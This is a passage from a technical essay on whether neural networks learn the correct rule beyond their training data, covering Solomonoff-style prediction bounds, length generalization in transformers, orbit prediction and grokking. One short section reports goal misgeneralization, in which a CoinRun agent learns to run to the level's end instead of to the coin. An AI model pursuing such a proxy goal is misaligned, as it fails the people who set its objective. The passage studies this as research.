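| outputs of random programs | an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss | every kind of network beat it |

The first result is the strongest, because an efficient algorithm computes the exact mixture for these Markov sources. The third is harder to interpret. The researchers calculated the limit from the length of the program that printed each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. Other programs may print the same sequence, so the ideal predictor's loss could be far below this limit. Beating the limit therefore doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the 15 algorithmic tasks.

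On Markov sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs got only somewhat worse. The exact mixture works at any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that their networks are universal, as Solomonoff's predictor is.

Another problem is that rare programs may never appear in the training data. A program with a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰ has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once among 64 million sequences. If it never appears, the network's forecasts for it depend on what the network has learned from other programs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that even a perfect fit to samples from Solomonoff's prior allows any behaviour on unseen inputs. Good results on such inputs must therefore come partly from the network's inductive bias.

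### Letting a network choose the programs

Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) found that training on the output of random computations also helps networks predict real data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) added a second network, the generator, which writes the programs whose output the first network, the learner, trains on. The generator gets a high reward when a program's output would move the learner's weights along the line of their recent movement. A reward for difficulty alone would favour random bytes, which are hard to predict but give the learner nothing to learn.

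The learner's loss on text, images, speech and music fell as a power law with increasing computation, although neither network trained on natural data. The researchers did use natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Given enough examples in its input, the learner could reverse strings with almost 100% accuracy. A learner trained on programs from a fixed prior that favours short ones improved much more slowly and showed little in-context learning.

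Both learners used the same programming language, and the fixed prior gave every program a positive probability. Universality alone was therefore not enough for fast progress. In 164 million programs sampled from the fixed prior, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci sequence. They estimate that the fixed prior would take more than 53,000 rounds of training to produce one, whereas the generator produced one by round 512. A rule this rare under a prior contributes almost nothing to training, even though Solomonoff's bound covers it. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, so it is unclear whether the advantage persists in larger models.

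### Do language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim that ordinary language models already do. Their first theorem concerns programs that each contain a trained model and a compressed copy of a text x, and that use the model to decompress x and then continue it. The total weight of these programs, M̄(x), is part of the sum that defines Solomonoff's M(x), so M̄(x) is at most M(x). A lower training loss shortens the compressed text, which raises M̄(x).

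This is only a lower limit on M(x), and the proof doesn't show that it is close to M(x). Any computable predictor gives a similar limit, even one that treats every symbol as a coin flip. Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the universal machine, so the programs needn't include them. For GPT-2 small, at 16 bits per weight, this shortens each program by about 2 billion bits. As Sterkenburg objected, any method can count as an approximation if the machine is designed around it.

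Wan and Mei claim in their second theorem that a model's forecasts approximate Solomonoff's. The proof replaces the ratio M(xa)/M(x) with M̄(xa)/M̄(x), but lower limits on two numbers don't determine their ratio. The same steps would apply to the coin-flip predictor, which never learns to expect another 0 after a long run of 0s. Wan and Mei also found that language models classify texts better when their input includes examples they were unsure about rather than confident about. This may be useful, but it doesn't test whether the models weight programs by length.

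*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) concludes that there is no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) opposes Wan and Mei's view and uses a more relevant test. Predictors see the first 16 bits of an ambiguous sequence and must predict the next 64, so their forecasts depend on how they weight the competing rules.

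### How a small average gap can hide a large error

Coming close to the lowest average loss may not be enough for the mixture argument to give a trained network a useful guarantee on each source. Genewein and colleagues divide a network's loss on a source into the source's own randomness, the ideal predictor's extra loss, and the gap between the ideal predictor and the network. They average this gap over sequences from the whole mixture, but the loss on one source depends on the gap for that source's sequences, which can be much larger.

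Li and Teng calculate how much larger. Suppose the network's average loss per sequence is at most η bits above the mixture's. For a source with prior weight w, they prove that

cumulative squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The new term, η/w, arises because the source supplies only a share w of the data, so η/w extra bits of loss on its sequences add only η to the average. Under Solomonoff's prior, a source of complexity K has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the bound is of order K + η2ᴷ. Ignoring constants, if η is 0.01 and K is 30, η2ᴷ is about ten million, compared with a bound of 30 for the ideal predictor.

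Li and Teng also show that the bound is tight, using a source that prints one fixed sequence with a rare opening.

1. Let q be the probability that the mixture gives to the opening.
2. Start with the ideal predictor and change only its forecasts for the N symbols of the sequence that follow the opening. Make each of these forecasts 50% for 0 and 50% for 1.
3. Each change costs at most one bit on average, and only when a sequence starts with the opening. The average loss therefore rises by at most qN bits, so N can be as large as η/q.
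4. On the fixed sequence, each changed forecast has a squared error of 1/2, so the total is about η/(2q).

If q is 2⁻³⁰ and η is 0.01, the predictor gives 0 and 1 equal probability about 10.7 million times in a row, with a total squared error of about 5.4 million. Li and Teng find infinitely many sources for which q is of order 2⁻ᴷ. Each source begins with a run of 1s, then a 0, then a string of bits that is as long as the run of 1s and has no short description. Everything after that is 0s. The altered predictor can therefore still give 0 and 1 equal probability after millions of 0s.

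Short sequences limit the total error but don't prevent the failure. With the same opening, replacing 256 forecasts with coin flips raises the average loss by at most 0.00000024 bits, far too little to notice in training.

No computable predictor can keep η finite when the stream is endless and the prior is the full universal prior. If one could, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. The theorem is useful for real networks only when sequences have a fixed length, where the same proof works.

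### Average performance and other test sources

The same gap hardly matters on average. If we draw a source at random according to the prior weights, the expected cumulative error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 when η is 0.01. The source with the rare opening has an error of 5.4 million, but its weight is 2⁻³⁰, so it adds only 0.005 to the average. Li and Teng suggest that this is why models can do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, and still do badly on rare tasks.

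Their theorem on shifted sources covers the cases in between. Suppose the test gives each source at most C times its weight in training. The average excess error, compared with the ideal mixture for the test sources, is then at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

| C | Limit on the average excess error when η = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 7,600 |
| 2³⁰ | about 7.5 million |

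The last row includes a test on a single source whose prior weight was 2⁻³⁰. Changing the universal machine also shifts the weights. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to 10 bits, C can be about a million.

Designers can protect a rare family of tasks by giving it a larger share of the training data. With a share of 1%, C is 100 and the limit is 8.9, however rare the family was originally. Designers can also measure the loss on each family separately, since a gap of η within a family adds at most η ln 2 to its average error. Both methods require knowing in advance which families matter.

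Li and Teng extend the average guarantee to networks trained on finitely many sequences. The error due to limited data falls exponentially with the number of sequences, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence, so it can be extremely slow.

### Which rules keep the guarantee

A network whose loss is close to the minimum keeps nearly all of the mixture's guarantee on average over its training sources, but it keeps a bound close to Solomonoff's for an individual source only if that source is common enough. When η is 0.01, the term η2ᴷ exceeds K once K reaches about 10 bits, and it doubles with each further bit. Halving η raises that threshold by only about one bit. To cover parity, which takes 136 bits, η would have to be around 10⁻³⁹. In the experiment with changing coins, networks came within about 0.01 bits of the ideal. For random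 programs, nobody can measure the gap from the ideal, because the ideal loss is too hard to compute.

A network may still learn a rare rule well, but only targeted training data or evidence that its inductive bias favours the rule could give any assurance that it will.

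## Does good prediction fix the rule outside the training data?

A network can predict every source in its training data well and still be wrong about inputs that none of those sources produce. The bounds on total error don't exclude this. Bushnaq's bound allows the source of the inputs to change, but it applies to a learner that keeps receiving correct labels after the change. A network whose weights stay fixed after training isn't corrected in this way.

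Strings longer than any in training give a clear test because the researcher knows the correct answer at every length. If a learner trained only on strings up to length 20 has adopted either parity or the rival rule, its answer to one string of length 21 shows which rule it adopted.

### When short strings settle the rule

Chen and colleagues ask how long the training strings must be to leave only one candidate rule. Suppose the correct rule has complexity at most c and the learner sees the label of every string up to length n. If two rules within that complexity limit agree on all those strings but differ on a longer one, any learner will give the same answer whichever rule is correct, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. If there is no such pair, the simplest rule that fits the labels must be correct at every length. So no learner can always find the correct rule from shorter strings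 than a learner that picks the simplest fit needs.

The first section's limit of 2c − 2 for finite automata with up to c states follows from a standard argument that compares two automata by sorting their states into groups.

1. Put the states of both automata into one pool, which has at most 2c states. Sort them into two groups, accepting and rejecting.
2. Split the groups according to what happens from each state on all strings of length 1, then length 2, and so on. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will.
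3. There can be at most 2c groups, and the sorting began with two, so it ends after at most 2c − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the automata accept exactly the same strings.

A learner given a limit on the number of states can therefore signal when it has succeeded. With a limit of 43 states, enough for the rival, it can do so after receiving complete data on strings up to length 84. But there are about 4 × 10²⁵ binary strings up to that length, so nobody could supply that data, even for automata this small.

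For each size of context-free grammar, there is a length such that any two grammars of that size that agree on all strings up to that length define the same language. This length exists because there are only finitely many grammars of each size. But no program can compute it, or even an upper limit on it, from the size. If one could, we could decide whether two grammars define the same language by comparing them on all strings up to the limit, and that problem is undecidable. Chen and colleagues show the converse. If a program can decide whether two descriptions give the same rule, it can also compute a sufficient length for descriptions up to a given size. It goes through all pairs of these descriptions, skips the equivalent ones, finds the shortest string that separates each remaining pair, and takes the length of the longest string found.

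Chen and colleagues also study C-RASP, a small programming language that researchers use to model transformers. Its programs count symbols, add and subtract the counts, and compare the results. For example, one program accepts strings with a majority of 1s by checking whether twice the number of 1s exceeds the string's length. For one-layer programs with whole-number constants up to T, strings of length proportional to T² are enough to determine the rule. They also found a computable limit on the length needed for a restricted class of two-layer programs, in which some counts depend on earlier comparisons.

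*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no computable limit exists for two-layer programs in general. The proof turns any polynomial equation with whole-number unknowns into a program that accepts a string only if the string's symbol counts solve the equation. No algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions, so no algorithm can compute a limit on how far one must search before concluding that such a program accepts nothing.

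The result carries over to some transformers. In a transformer, each position gathers information from earlier ones through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the symbols and their positions. If the network rounds its numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, there is no computable limit on the required string length. If it also rounds inside attention, the required length is at most exponential in the network's size, and some rules need strings that long. For example, the rule "exactly n 1s" agrees with "accept nothing" on every string shorter than n symbols. If n is a 40-bit number, the first disagreement can come at around a trillion symbols.

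### An idealised learner for transformers

These worst cases don't determine which rules transformers learn in practice. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an idealised learner to predict which rules transformers learn, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. For each n, the learner considers transformers that can read up to n symbols. It sees the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2 and keeps only the transformers that reproduce them exactly. Among these, it picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score increases with the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights, among other things, and penalises attention that depends on position alone.

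Their theorem covers rules that a single algorithm can compute at every length while using positions in only two ways. The algorithm may use a repeating pattern, such as whether a position is odd or even, and it may look at nearby positions a fixed distance away. For any such rule, once n is large enough, the learner always picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n. The proof resembles Gold's enumeration argument, because the complexity scores stay below a fixed limit, which leaves only finitely many algorithms, and every wrong one eventually contradicts an example. As in Gold's theorem, the proof does not establish how large n must be.

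The assumptions are strong. The learner has complete data, fits them perfectly, and minimises a score that ordinary training doesn't include. It is also limited to transformers whose use of position doesn't change when the input moves to another part of the window. Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep the position penalty small, but they leave the effects of gradient training and incomplete data to future work. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C*-RASP, also with a guarantee for an idealised learner.

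The theorem covers every rule that has a C-RASP program using positions in these two ways. One such rule accepts strings of a's whose length is even, because a program can check whether the last position is odd or even. No such program exists for parity on strings that mix two symbols, or for the rule "the last symbol other than e is b", although a two-state automaton can recognize the latter. Huang and colleagues also rule out such programs for copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. On an input of 2N symbols, these programs can pass at most a constant times log N bits from the first half to the second, and such tasks need far more.

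The researchers tested the predictions by training transformers on inputs up to length 50 and running them on inputs up to length 150. Of the 17 regular languages they used, 13 had a suitable program and four provably had none. The transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 but not on the other four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, also matched the theory. The researchers had chosen training settings that worked well up to about length 100, so only the results on lengths 101 to 150 are a fully independent test.

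This is good evidence that the theory captures something about the bias of transformers. The bias comes from the architecture, since LSTMs did well on all 17 languages in earlier work. But a network that works at length 150 may fail at length 1,000. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* notes that performance in such experiments always gets worse at long enough lengths, even when the network can express the correct rule.

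### A few long strings or many short ones

The same paper describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with up to 3 billion weights, trained on 15-digit additions, could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit additions let models add 60-digit numbers, but more examples made little difference beyond a certain point.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a theory of this trade-off for fixed-precision transformers without positional information. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. One can combine a trained network and the correct one into a single automaton, with a state that means they have disagreed. Deleting symbols that don't change the state leaves the final state the same. So if the longest chain of state changes has C steps, any disagreement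 also occurs on some string of at most C symbols. If the two networks agree on all strings up to length C, they therefore agree on every string.

Length matters even more with random strings than with complete data. Suppose there are two symbols and C is 20. In the worst case, only about one in a million strings of length 20 goes through all 20 changes, because every symbol has to be the right one. At length 40, at least half of the strings do. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples needed for the guarantee by a factor of at least 500,000. Lengthening the strings beyond 40 helps much less.

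The guarantee with random strings limits only the error rate on longer random strings, which is weaker than agreement on every string. It also assumes that the learner uses guess and check or picks any weights that fit. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are too large to give realistic numbers. They tested the predictions with ordinary gradient training on three families of tasks, including detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. Among runs that fitted all the training labels, longer training strings sharply reduced the number of examples needed to succeed on strings five times as long as those in training.

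The theory excludes parity because an automaton for parity has to keep returning to the "even" state. Training on more or longer strings can't make a network of this kind compute parity at every length.

### Two goals with the same rewards

Training data can also leave open which goal an agent learns. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

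More training on the original levels could not have corrected this, because both goals fitted every reward. The agent's inductive bias determined which one it learned. The remedy is to add training levels with the coin in other places, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also applies to problems that don't involve them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a network would resemble after learning to predict orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planetary positions from 10 million solar systems. Its forecasts for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

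They then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. An equation-finding program looked for a formula that matched the network's outputs on each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

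The orbits alone could not have determined the force on a planet, because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's mass, whereas the force is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true force values from each test system, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits carry information about both masses, but the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

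A transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. Its top choice for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. The researchers then trained it on small sets of new labels that depended only on the board, and checked how it labelled other positions. It tended to give different boards the same label, especially when they allowed the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, it scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves.

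This result concerns how the network adapts to a new task, and the network may still have more information about the board. Two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different moves later, so a network that predicts whole games well must distinguish many such boards. But learning to predict games didn't make that information easy to reuse.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to past positions during training, which stopped small forecasting errors from building up. They then varied the number of past positions given to the network and measured how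 well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from its internal activity, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect fit.

| Positions visible | Score for gravitational force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough in principle to forecast the orbit, because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity. But the network that saw 100 positions made better forecasts, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by their predictions would therefore have favored the one closer to Kepler's approach.

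The scores show that the information is present but not that the network uses it to make forecasts. This test was also easier than Vafa and colleagues' test, because the central mass was always the same and the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with Newton's law would perform much better in unfamiliar situations, but they describe this as speculation.

### From memorising to a general algorithm

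Networks trained on modular arithmetic give a more encouraging result. When adding modulo 113, numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A network may first memorise the sums in its training data and do badly on all others, then start to get the others right after much more training on the same data. Power and colleagues described this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined a small transformer that had grokked this task. They found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle, which handles the wrapping automatically.

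DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how the complexity of such networks changes during training. A trained network's weights contain a lot of random detail left over from their starting values and from training, so compressing them directly gives a file that is far too large. The researchers therefore simplified the weights as much as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

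DeMoss and colleagues trained networks with their own regulariser, a penalty that discourages complex weights. The networks' complexity rose as they memorised the training data and fell as they began to generalise. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the data, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised. DeMoss and colleagues argue that weight decay may not be enough to keep complexity low, because small weights can still store information in their fine detail. They therefore added noise to the weights during training, which makes such detail useless.

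This is the pattern MDL would predict if training were a search for a short description, and the regulariser pushed training towards one. A similar penalty won't necessarily work elsewhere. In the parity experiments described earlier, training with a description-length objective ended far from the short solution.

For modulus 113 there are only 12,769 ordered pairs, so a researcher can check every answer and confirm that the network computes the correct function. But the test pairs come from the same 12,769 as the training pairs, and the network can't take any other input. Grokking shows that gradient training can replace memorised answers with a general algorithm, but this experiment doesn't test that algorithm on larger inputs.

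Test accuracy also doesn't always show which method a network uses internally. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) explained grokking as compression and measured a network's complexity by the number of different linear functions it applies. With this measure, they found a network that switched during training between two solutions that both generalised.

### Systems that write out steps or run code

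Most of these experiments used small networks that had learned a single task and had to answer without writing intermediate steps. A frontier language model can write such steps, and many systems can also write and run programs. To compute parity, for example, a model can go through the string and write "even" or "odd" after each symbol, using only its last note and the next symbol. Chen and colleagues report that some tasks on which transformers fail at greater lengths become possible when the network has space to write intermediate steps.

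Writing out steps introduces errors. If each step is right 99.99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting 10,000 steps right is about 37%. A system that runs `s.count("1")%2==0` avoids this because the Python interpreter does the counting. A transformer's inability to compute parity in one pass therefore doesn't limit what such a system can do.

The training labels still don't determine whether the system should write this program or the rival's. A model trained on a lot of human code will probably produce parity, but that bias comes from its other training data. The practical advantage is that a person can read the program and notice the clause `len(s)>20`, which is much harder to find in a network's weights.

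Vafa and colleagues also gave a small test to three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the true size of the force at 10 of them. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining positions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The result is little evidence about newer systems, or about a system that can test candidate formulas by running code.

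### What would show that a network has the correct rule

High accuracy on longer random strings is useful evidence, but it can't exclude a rule that fails on even longer strings or on a rare pattern. A better test uses inputs on which plausible rival rules give different answers, though it can exclude only the rivals that someone has thought of. For orbits, a researcher could give the planet a sudden push halfway through its path. A network that fits one ellipse to the whole history should predict the wrong path after the push, while one that calculates the force from the latest positions should still predict correctly.

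Researchers can also try to extract the rule from the network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a program in a language related to C-RASP, then intervene on parts of the program to find a small portion that reproduces the network's behaviour. For small transformers that had generalised to longer inputs, the method often recovered simple, readable programs. Such a program is stronger evidence than test accuracy alone, because it gives a reason to expect success at untested lengths.

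To show that the network has the correct rule, one would have to prove that the extracted program matches the network on every possible input and that the program computes the correct rule. Checking each input is infeasible even for a network limited to 1,000 binary symbols, which has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. A proof would have to use structure in the weights, such as the angles in the modular addition network. It would also need an exact statement of the correct rule, which exists for parity but not for most tasks people give language models.
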